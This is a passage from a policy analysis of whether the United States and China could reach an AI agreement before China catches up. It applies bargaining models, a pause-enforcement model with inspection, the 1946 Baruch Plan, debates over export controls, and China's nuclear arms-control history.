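Suppose the two countries agree on 80–20 and the follower then catches up. It could now get 40 by racing, twice what the agreement gives it, so it would demand new terms and could credibly threaten to leave. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side expects to grow stronger and cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Fearon stresses that this can happen even when neither side is greedy or misinformed. The follower may sincerely prefer the deal to a race, but both sides can see that it will have a reason to reopen the terms later, and the stronger side fears the terms it will have to accept then.

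Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. Large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to break down, even though some agreement would be better for both sides than fighting. Speed matters because the weaker side can compensate the stronger one only until the balance shifts.

The worked example can show this if the stake pays out 10 a year for ten years. Under an 80–20 agreement the leader receives 8 a year. If the follower reaches parity after n years and renegotiates to an equal split, the leader then receives 5 a year. Its total is

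8n + 5(10 − n) = 50 + 3n

Racing at the start is worth 70, so the agreement is better for the leader only if it lasts almost seven years. Even if the follower gave the leader everything until parity, the total would be only 50 + 5n, which reaches 70 only if parity is at least four years away. If the follower will catch up in two years, nothing it can offer today will match what the leader expects from racing immediately. Powell concludes that the temporarily strong side will then use its power to secure a better outcome while it can.

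A leader that has ruled out a sprint, by contrast, gains 3 for every year the agreement lasts, compared with waiting for parity and splitting equally, so even a short deal would be worth having.

One proposal in *Before parity* has this weakness. Washington would hold back its strongest models now in return for Beijing's promise to do the same if a Chinese model ever moves ahead. China would have to keep that promise after it had become the stronger side and had already benefited from American restraint.

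International law would help only a little in holding China to a deal. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, lets a country withdraw because of a fundamental change in circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change. Everyone foresees that China may catch up, so catching up would be a poor legal excuse for withdrawing. But no court could make China comply, and Finke assumes that great powers would keep such an agreement mainly to protect their reputations. He mentions proposals for stronger enforcement, in which each side would hold keys to the other's AI infrastructure and could shut it down by withholding them.

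The other solution is an agreement that slows the shift in power. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by limiting its own new strength, because its rival then has less reason to act first. For AI, this could mean a cap on training that held both countries roughly where they were. The leader's chance of winning a race would stay near 0.8, and the follower would gain no new leverage to demand better terms. A dialogue or a declared norm would not slow the shift. The argument for bargaining early is therefore strongest for a verified limit, which is also the kind of deal China would find hardest to accept.

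### How long a pause could hold

Freezing capabilities does not quite freeze the balance of power, because both countries can keep buying chips. In November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of how long a pause could last under these conditions. In it, both countries stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research, and each can secretly break the agreement.

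The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader. Diffusion closes about 11% of the gap each month and at first provides 81% of the follower's progress. The follower has less to learn as the gap narrows, so it would need 12 months, twice its original lag, to catch a leader that had stopped. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time as inputs from the AI Futures Project. The 81% is the share required for the model to reproduce them.

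Compute doubles every six months during the pause, and the speed of research rises with the square root of compute. A follower that started cheating after one year would therefore catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same.

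To find out when this becomes fatal, Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival cheats gets 0.6. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month. If they discover it in time, the other country restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets only the 1.0 from racing. With w months in which to respond, the chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating if

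m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w

Successful cheating adds 2.2 to the value of a race, and keeping the pause adds 1.5. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months, and voluntary cooperation is then impossible.

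Gan's other cases show how much this date depends on the circumstances:

| Case | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 12.0 | 25.5 |
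| Follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace, not 13% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never |
| Leader would get 60% of control in a race, not 50% | 12.0 | 2.9 |

The best argument for bargaining early is that a pause is harder to enforce once the follower has as much compute as the leader. Such a follower would catch up in 4.4 months, even if it started six months behind. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Neither country would pay for that much, though a pause could begin if monitoring cost half as much. The United States could therefore wait until no pause was enforceable at a price both sides would accept. This result does not depend much on the values Gan chose, because a shorter time to respond always requires more monitoring.

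A larger share of control for the leader, however, makes a pause harder to sustain. Gan assumes that a pause preserves the division of control that a race would have produced. If that division favours the leader, the follower gains less from the pause and is more tempted to cheat. With the leader at 60%, the pause can hold for only about three months. At 80%, the figure in the worked example, Gan's formulas allow no pause at all. The follower would not pay for enough monitoring to deter its own cheating, and if the leader cheated, the follower would do better to wait than to restart. A large lead brings the leader better terms, but to make an agreement last, it might have to give the follower more than the follower's present weakness would justify.

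The 18.9-month date depends on inputs that nobody has measured. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost is only illustrative. The model also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's simulation, a leader that ignored the cheating and waited out a three-year pause would still be first to build AI that surpassed human scientists in every field. Cheating would then be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead.

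When a pause can hold also depends on the assumed chance that a race ends in catastrophe, which is 40% in the main example. At 80%, the figure from Gan's simulations, the leader would at first be too afraid of a race to restart if the follower cheated, and a pause could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At 28%, a pause is worth so little that it fails almost immediately.

China may also be a stronger follower than the one in the main example, which does only as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. The 16-to-1 compute ratio estimated by the Institute for Progress would give China about 6% of American compute. Under Gan's square-root rule, Chinese laboratories with that much compute would do research at a quarter of the American pace if they were equally skilled. The closest case in the table is a follower at 27% of the leader's pace, and a pause could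 hold against it for eight months.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout. Even with affordable inspection, each country does best by racing if it expects the other to race. Gan shows that a pause could last under certain conditions, but not that two rival governments would begin one.

### An early offer in 1946

The United States once made an offer from a much stronger position than it has now. In June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mines, and would have broad powers to inspect. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only after the controls were working.

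Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and arrange the controls afterwards. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

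The Americans' four-year monopoly on the bomb was not enough to get the Soviet Union to accept the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and the plan would have made him abandon it and open Soviet territory to inspectors while the Americans still had their weapons. Even after dismantling their bombs, the Americans would have known how to make more. A follower that expects to reach parity compares an offer with what it could get once it has caught up, as well as with what it could get by racing today.

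The history after 1946 also gives the early-bargaining argument some support. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, and they first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. By then the United States had to accept rough equality with a rival it had once hoped to keep from getting the bomb. The terms did get worse for the leader, as the argument predicts, but the better terms had never been available. *Before parity* is doubtful about early talks on control because of this history.

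The Baruch Plan is a harsh test of early bargaining because it required the most intrusive kind of agreement all at once, and historians disagree about whether Washington expected Moscow to accept it. A modest proposal might have done better, and most of what Bessent wants from China is modest. The plan's failure is strongest as evidence against the hope that a lead will persuade China to accept a verified limit on American terms.

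### Reasons for a leader to hold back

Some critics think the leader should not offer a deal, because it has more to give up. Fox News reported this view after Biden and Xi discussed AI in San Francisco in 2023. Gordon Chang of the Gatestone Institute argued that the United States had little to gain from China, which would use any agreement to catch up. He also expected companies to treat a deal as proof that sharing technology with China was safe. Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies added that American companies would trade away whatever leverage they had for access to the Chinese market.

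The bargaining example already accounts for the leader having more to lose by giving it 80 and the follower 20. A mutual pause would not help China catch up if China kept to it. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from a pause. Of that, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe, which the leader gets even if it learns nothing from the follower. Chang's worry about sharing technology is harder to answer. Faster diffusion would shorten China's catch-up time and weaken any later agreement, so exchanging safety practices could disadvantage the leader even if it did not limit anyone's models.

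Verification can also expose secrets, and the leader has more secrets worth stealing. Gan's model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not the loss of secrets. If that loss were as great a burden as the resources spent on each inspection, no pause could begin, even in the main example. The leader alone could prevent a pause, because both countries must agree to commit the resources. Inspectors could enforce a limit on the size of data centres by counting chips and measuring electricity, without reading any code. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require more than this, because its inspectors would also see code and data.

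Trump accepts that the United States is ahead but draws the opposite conclusion from Bessent's. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters on 26 September, just after his summit with Xi, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, as reported in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Whatever his political reasons, the view makes sense in the bargaining example if the lead lasts. A leader whose chance of winning stays at 0.8 can get its 80 at any time, so it has no need to hurry.

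But a lasting lead would justify only delaying a deal. Even a leader certain to win should prefer a deal to a race, because it would lose 10 by racing and end up with 90. It would reject bargaining altogether only if it believed that racing did it little harm or benefited it. Trump seems to believe this. In September he compared warnings about the dangers of AI to "hoaxes" and said that people who wanted to slow AI development were trying to stop American progress.

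If racing benefited the leader by 10 instead of harming it, racing would be worth 90 to the leader, which is also the most the follower would concede, so they would have nothing left to bargain over. Bessent and Trump therefore disagree more about whether the race is dangerous than about the size of the lead. Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" in November is consistent with his earlier view as long as the guardrails slow nobody down. For example, the leader would give up very little by agreeing to an incident channel, however long its lead was.

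## Working out whether the follower gains by dealing now or waiting

China can turn down even a good American offer if it expects better terms later. When the two countries divide a stake of 100, the follower gets 20 if the leader is well ahead and 50 if they are at parity. Beijing therefore has to weigh the gains from an agreement now against its chances of catching up.

### What an early deal could give China

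A country that cannot overtake the leader by speeding up may still gain by getting the leader to slow down. How much it gains depends on the kind of limit the two countries agree on. If each country froze its models at their current level, China would stay about seven months behind. If they instead set a shared ceiling at the level of today's best American models, American companies would have to stop immediately, but Chinese companies could continue until they caught up. China therefore has good reason to prefer a ceiling, while the United States has good reason to prefer a freeze.

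The leader might still accept equal terms. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers treaties enforced by special hardware in AI chips. It finds that even a country with an 80% chance of winning the race might join one, under plausible assumptions about the value of victory and the risk of doom. The follower could win over a more reluctant leader by offering concessions.

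Chinese leaders may also want a limit to guard against a decisive American advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that a rival with vastly more powerful AI would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of that AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) likewise expects countries shut out of the frontier to feel threatened if advanced AI could endanger their security, sovereignty or regime.

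Terrorists with a biological weapon, or an AI system that nobody controls, would endanger both countries. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks he announced in May were meant to keep AI models away from terrorist groups. This shared danger gives China a reason to seek some kinds of deal, whether or not it is behind. The United States has its own reasons to secure its strongest models, and China benefits from that without a deal. China would find it harder to keep its own models from terrorists, because most of its leading ones are free for anyone to download.

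A bilateral deal would also confirm China's status as a leading AI power. In May, Bessent spoke of "two AI superpowers", according to Avcioglu, and a forum with only two members leaves out every other country with AI ambitions. But the dialogue agreed in September already gives Beijing most of this recognition, so status is a weak reason to accept a more demanding deal.

### What China could lose by signing

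A freeze would keep China behind permanently, or at least for as long as the treaty lasted. Inspection would be another drawback. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the access that inspectors would need. Inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. But a country could split a forbidden training run among many small sites, and a site with 5,000 H100 chips uses only about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres, including military ones. To find out what the chips were doing, they might rerun some of the work in a data centre that both sides trusted, or read the code. Most of the less intrusive methods need years of development.

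An honest count of China's chips would also reveal how many had arrived illegally. Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard doubts that Beijing wants any discussion that draws attention to its spying or endangers its supply networks (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, 2026).

If the leader stopped, China would also lose the chance to learn from it. ChinaTalk gives the example of American laboratories holding back new models for an extra six months. If following the leader is worth about six months of progress, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly that much new material to learn from, and the balance might hardly change. A pause that China had bargained for could therefore slow China too, even if nobody enforced it there.

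Some Chinese thinkers regard following as a sensible strategy. In Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong argues that China is relatively weak at original breakthroughs but excels at applying and scaling them. He thinks it should keep roughly level in the most urgent areas without trying to crush its opponent. A government that thought this way could accept a lag of a few months and would see little need to make concessions to get a limit.

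### The break-even chance of catching up

Suppose the follower rejects 20 and waits. If it catches up, it bargains at parity and gets 50. If it falls further back, so that the leader's chance of winning a race rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the midpoint of the acceptable deals gives it only 10. In the meantime it pays a cost c for racing, which includes money, chips and the risk of an accident. With a chance p of catching up, waiting is worth

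50p + 10(1 − p) − c = 10 + 40p − c

Waiting is better than taking 20 now if

p > (10 + c) ÷ 40

If racing costs 6, the follower should wait only if its chance of catching up is above 40%. If racing costs 18, that chance must be above 70%. The cost depends partly on how long the race lasts. At 2 a year, three years of racing cost 6 and nine years cost 18, so a follower that expects to take longer to catch up needs a higher chance of success to justify waiting.

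The other inputs matter as much. In general, the break-even chance is the value of a deal now, minus the value of falling back, plus the value lost by racing, all divided by the difference in value between catching up and falling back.

| What changes | Break-even chance if racing costs 6 | Break-even chance if racing costs 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 70% |
| Inspection costs the follower 5 | 27.5% | 57.5% |
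| The leader adds chips worth 10 to the follower | 65% | 95% |
| Falling further back leaves the follower with nothing | 52% | 76% |
| Failing to catch up leaves the follower no worse off than now | 20% | 60% |

A high break-even chance favours a deal. Fear of a decisive American advantage raises the break-even chance, because it makes falling further behind worse, while dislike of inspectors lowers it. The last row describes a country that can stay close behind the leader indefinitely, and so risks little by waiting, though it still bears the cost of the race.

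Following closely does less to raise a follower's chance of drawing level. Gan proves that a follower cannot overtake a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the model's main example, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full pace, and the leader could stay ahead by spending less than 1% of its compute on improving its models. Learning from the leader keeps the follower close but stops helping once it has caught up. To reach 50 while American companies keep advancing, China would need much stronger research of its own and the chips to support it.

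Leaders of Chinese AI laboratories differ on their chances of catching up. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought it realistic to catch up in three to five years.

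If the follower loses 2 for each year it waits, waiting three to five years loses it 6 to 10, which makes the break-even chance 40–50%. Lin's estimate is less than half of that. He might give parity better odds, since drawing level is easier than surpassing the leader, but those odds would have to be at least twice his estimate to justify waiting. Yao's forecast could justify waiting. Both men spoke before Kimi K3 reached third place in one ranking in July and Washington restricted rented chips in November. In September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University still called the gap "narrow and fragile", according to The Korea Times. By late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting delays at Chinese laboratories. If Beijing's expectations followed the news, its estimate of p would have risen in the summer and fallen in the autumn.

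China has to choose between dealing now and waiting only if the deal is a verified limit that would keep it from catching up. A dialogue or a channel for handling incidents wouldn't change its chances of catching up, so it could accept either and keep racing. A loosely enforced limit would tempt China to sign now and demand new terms once it had caught up. This commitment problem makes the leading country wary of such promises.

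### The argument for maximum pressure

If a low chance of catching up makes a deal more attractive to China, Washington could try to lower that chance. Chris McGuire recommends this in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit in May. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden and was earlier the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

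McGuire accepts that both countries want to keep biological weapons out of terrorists' hands, but argues that Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind. He puts China eight months behind and says it believes it can close the gap. He argues that it will therefore reject any limit that would stop it from catching up, and will use safety talks to seek technology, as he says it did in Geneva in 2024. He also says Chinese strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. He expects that even if China signed a limit, nobody could verify it and China would probably not comply.

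He sees three ways to change this:

1. Washington could relax its export controls and let China catch up, then hope that China kept any agreement and did not turn its stronger AI against the United States.
2. It could tighten the controls as far as possible and widen the lead, while holding talks about safety alone.
3. It could leave its policy unchanged and wait for an AI crisis frightening enough to change Chinese priorities, as the Cuban Missile Crisis changed American and Soviet ones.

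McGuire rejects relaxation because it would make American security depend on Chinese goodwill, and he rejects waiting because it relies on a disaster. He believes that closing every loophole in the controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. If China were that far behind and afraid of what American AI could do to it, it would welcome even modest limits on the United States and have little leverage over the terms. It would also be more likely to comply, because superior American models would help Washington detect and punish violations. McGuire wanted Trump to use the May summit to create the conditions for a later agreement, not to seek one yet.

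His lower figure for the lead is plausible. He says China will make only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American companies have. That ratio of 50 to 1 is between five and six doublings. At 3.25 months per doubling, the lead would be about 18 months, assuming China loses both access to American chips and the benefit of distillation. By the same formula, a 24-month lead would require a ratio of about 167 to 1.

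The larger difficulty is that pressure also worsens the terms China can expect. Suppose it raised the leader's chance of winning to 0.9 and Washington used the whole advantage in negotiations. The follower's share would fall to 10, and falling back again might leave it with nothing. If racing still cost 6, the break-even chance would be (10 + 6) ÷ 50, or 32%, down from 40%, so a smaller chance of success would justify refusing. If Washington widened its lead but kept offering 20, the break-even chance would rise to 52%. Maximum pressure therefore works best with generous terms, but McGuire's plan rules out the concession China has asked for most often.

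China would also have to believe that Washington would negotiate once the United States had a longer lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down, because there is no agreement on how large a lead would be enough. If Beijing agrees, it has no reason to expect the United States to limit its AI in return for China falling behind.

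McGuire's own history suggests that a lead is not enough to produce a deal. By his account, American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, although the United States had been ahead since 1945. They reached two agreements within nine months of the crisis.

### Why a larger lead might make China less willing

*Before parity*, the essay in China Books Review, expects no credible talks on controlling AI until China has comparable capabilities. A formal model gives one reason for this. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two countries choose between pausing and racing. A country that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. When the leader is pausing, the follower also prefers to pause only if

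C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))P ÷ 0.15 − 1

C is the harm from losing control of AI, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. W is the advantage of winning, from 0 to 1. B is the boost from racing against a rival that has paused, and P is the leader's chance of winning when both do the same thing. In one of the paper's cases, the winner takes everything and both sides are fairly sure who is stronger, so W is 1 and B is 1.5. At parity, the follower will keep a pause if it thinks losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, the follower's threshold rises to 3.1 and the leader's falls almost to zero.

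The difference comes from what each side could gain by cheating. A follower that raced while the leader paused would raise its chance of winning from 20% to 53%, whereas a leader that raced while the follower paused would raise its chance only from 80% to 95%. In the outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader is frightened enough to pause, and the follower uses the pause to try to overtake it. Parity doesn't guarantee restraint either. If both countries fear a catastrophe too little, they race, and neither will risk letting the other go first.

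This model has no inspectors, which limits what we can conclude from it. Both countries are always better off in the model if both pause than if both race, because a mutual pause lowers the danger without changing either country's chance of winning. The follower therefore still wants a mutual pause when the lead is large, but it is also more tempted to break one. McGuire expects the opposite because he thinks the leader would catch the cheating.

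Gan's calculations partly support both sides. Pressure gives the leader longer to respond to cheating. Slowing the follower's own research by 25% raises its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises it to 14.9. But pressure may also increase the share of control that the leader would win in a race. If that share rises from 50% to just 55%, the last date at which a pause can hold moves forward from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

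Other critics think pressure undermines the talks themselves. The Cairo Review's 2025 article *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American controls have turned AI into a contest that each side believes only one can win, and have blocked any international safety regime. It recommends a bilateral forum on advanced AI and, to build confidence, fewer controls on hardware for running models. The Los Angeles Times reports that Beijing sees the controls as another American attempt to contain China's rise.

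Events in 2026 count against the strongest version of this view. China agreed to a dialogue in September while the main controls were still in force, and Xi discussed AI with Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened them. Pressure evidently does not prevent talks, but it is harder to tell whether it prevents concessions, because China has not yet had to make any.

### When the follower turns to sabotage or threats

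A follower that has lost hope of catching up can try to stop the leader instead of dealing or waiting. *Before parity* warns that the further behind China thinks it is, the greater its incentive for sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to disable any AI project that threatens to give a rival a monopoly of power, and calls the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country might hold back its most ambitious project because it knows a rival would attack it.

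Such a standoff depends on conditions that may not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that each country must be able to see the other's progress and damage its projects. Security at the laboratories would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments in. Training today uses many thousands of chips, which makes it fairly visible and vulnerable, but new methods could make it harder to detect or damage.

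Taiwan is a more obvious target because it makes the most advanced AI chips. The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing might act against the island if it believed American companies using those chips were close to building AI that matched humans at all tasks. It also raises the possibility of pre-emptive cyber or conventional military attacks on the data centres that train the strongest models.

A weaker country could use threats to get an agreement that mostly binds the stronger one. Scher and Thiergart imagine a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and an AI system that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the Americans will use the system to build something far more capable, and threatens war unless they stop. The two governments then agree to slow American development and let China verify it. Monitoring falls mainly on the United States because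 China has so few chips, and China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains. Scher and Thiergart present this scenario as a hypothetical, not as their main forecast.

In the division of 100, a threat helps the follower only if carrying it out would hurt the leader more than the follower. Suppose that racing would now also bring an attack that takes 30 from the leader and 10 from the follower. Racing falls in value from 70 to 40 for the leader and from 10 to 0 for the follower. The leader's share in a deal both would accept now runs from 40 to 100, with a midpoint of 70, so the follower gets 30 instead of 20. Its gain of 10 is half the difference between the harm to the leader and the harm to itself. War over Taiwan might well hurt China as much as the United States, in which case threatening it would gain China nothing. The leader must also believe the threat,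 and may respond by protecting its data centres or attacking first.

McGuire could therefore be right that a long lead would make China want limits on American AI, but wrong about how China would pursue them. His plan relies on China's fear of American capabilities, and a frightened government may prefer coercion to negotiating with little leverage.

### Evidence that would decide between these views

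The views predict different Chinese behaviour as the new controls take effect from mid-February 2027. If McGuire is right, China should make more specific proposals for limits and fewer demands for chips as it falls further behind. If a deal requires near-parity, China should make serious proposals when its models are close to the frontier and stop when they fall back. If Beijing reacts mainly to containment, it should suspend the dialogue or make cooperation on safety conditional on looser export controls. More attacks on American laboratories, or explicit threats over their projects, would support the fear of sabotage.

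Export controls widen the American lead in AI but also offend Beijing, so a hostile response to them would not show which effect was responsible. An American breakthrough would widen the lead without any new restriction on China. If Beijing became more cooperative after breakthroughs but less cooperative after controls, that would suggest that a wider lead encourages cooperation but that the offense caused by controls outweighs this effect.

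The record so far isn't enough to separate these effects. China agreed to talks in a year when its models came close to the frontier and then slipped back, American controls changed several times, and AI became visibly more dangerous. Any of these could explain its interest in talks.

### Chips as the price of a deal

China's most consistent demand is relief from export controls. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials would "certainly bring them up" because the restrictions are the main obstacle to China's AI progress. American officials say the controls are not up for negotiation, but Beijing has some reason to doubt this. The United States used to bar sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and Trump allowed them in December 2025 after trade negotiations and a meeting with Xi. China obtained that concession without offering anything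 on AI safety.

China then bought fewer H200 chips than Washington expected. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Chinese companies did not want the chip, American permission to buy it would be worth little in a negotiation.

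But Chinese companies do want Nvidia's chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large imports. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year on mainland China's unofficial market, to roughly $900,000 or more. The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* reports that Chinese companies have also ordered about six million of a less powerful Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 5500, for about $70 billion.

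American limits also reduced the supply. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for buyers with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

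The weak orders therefore reflect the government's priorities more than the companies' needs. Beijing, which would negotiate any deal, is willing to leave its laboratories short of compute to avoid dependence on American suppliers. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese chips for running their models. This complicates any attempt to trade chips for safety, because chips that can run models but not train large ones would be the safest for Washington to sell, and Beijing wants its own industry to supply that market. Scher and Thiergart describe one way to make such chips, by linking 128 of them closely to each other but giving the group an outside connection too slow for a big training run.

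China would probably value chipmaking machines more than finished chips. Yao called the lack of them the main technical obstacle to catching up, and they would reduce China's dependence on the United States, whereas finished chips increase it. They are also the concession Washington would find hardest to make. In the division of 100, equipment that raised China's chance of catching up by 25 percentage points would be worth 10 to China, because catching up is worth 40 more than falling back. The United States would lose the same 10. Unless China gave something of equal value in return, the trade would only transfer part of the stake from the United States to China.

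A verified limit could change that, because it would let China use the chips in its economy but not to overtake the United States. Belfield proposes such an arrangement, in which only countries with an internationally certified system for regulating frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. To get the chips, China would have to accept the inspectors it has most reason to avoid. Washington would also have to discuss the controls it has declared off the agenda.

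## Using China's nuclear arms control record as a starting estimate

Bargaining models can show what China would gain from a deal, but their results depend on values that nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows. China's past behaviour provides a separate check. Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases, and then adjust it for how the current case differs. This makes them less likely to give too much weight to one dramatic summit.

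The most similar case is China's own history as a nuclear power much weaker than the United States. The Communist Party governed China then, as it does now, and other countries repeatedly asked China to accept limits before it had caught up. The Soviet Union also rejected limits while it was behind, when it refused the Baruch Plan, but that case is less similar because it involved a different government.

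### A test ban before China had the bomb

On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. All three already had nuclear weapons, while China was still more than a year from its first test. In 1955 Mao had ordered a full-scale effort to build a bomb, but China had lost Soviet help in 1959. Wu, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) that the three powers tried to bring China into the treaty to stop it from getting the bomb.

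China replied six days later with a much bigger proposal, summarised in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. Every country would ban and destroy all nuclear weapons, and a conference of heads of government would discuss how. The first steps would include closing all foreign military bases and ending all nuclear tests, including underground ones. Washington was never going to close its foreign bases, so China risked little by making the offer.

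China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964, 19 years after the United States. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, called the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty "a big fraud" that protected the nuclear monopoly of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Beijing promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It also explained why it was arming before negotiating: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." Beijing argued that a complete ban would become more likely once those powers' opponents also had the bomb.

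China never joined the treaty. It voluntarily gave up atmospheric tests in 1986, according to *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (Gallagher 2019). China could already test underground by then.

### Twenty-four years outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China would have given up much less under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognised five nuclear powers, including China, and let them keep their weapons. China still refused to sign, objecting that the treaty set one rule for the nuclear powers and another for everyone else. The United States had nearly 30,000 warheads at the time, and China had tested its first nuclear weapon only four years earlier.

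In 1982 China said that if the United States and the Soviet Union halved their arsenals and permanently stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, it would stop too and negotiate further cuts. But by 1988, according to Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, China was asking instead for vaguer "drastic" or "substantial" reductions. A Chinese promise to negotiate once the leading country has done more is therefore weak evidence that China will negotiate.

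China joined the treaty in 1992. Washington had made membership a condition for fully carrying out a 1985 agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation, and China's nuclear industry wanted the technology. Gallagher thinks this was not enough by itself. Washington and Moscow had also agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles and cut their long-range weapons, and the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea. Chinese leaders concluded that the superpowers were coming to share their view that nuclear weapons were useful only for retaliation. Many developing countries had also joined by then, which made it embarrassing for China to stay out. Gill and Medeiros put more weight on China's campaign to repair its reputation after the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings.

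### The nuclear limit China accepted

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and China had more to lose from it than the other nuclear powers. Gallagher counts 46 Chinese tests by 1996, compared with 1,030 American ones. A country with less test data finds it harder to change a warhead's design and be confident it will still work. China was also developing smaller warheads for mobile missiles and, unlike the other four nuclear powers, had not yet mastered putting several warheads on one missile.

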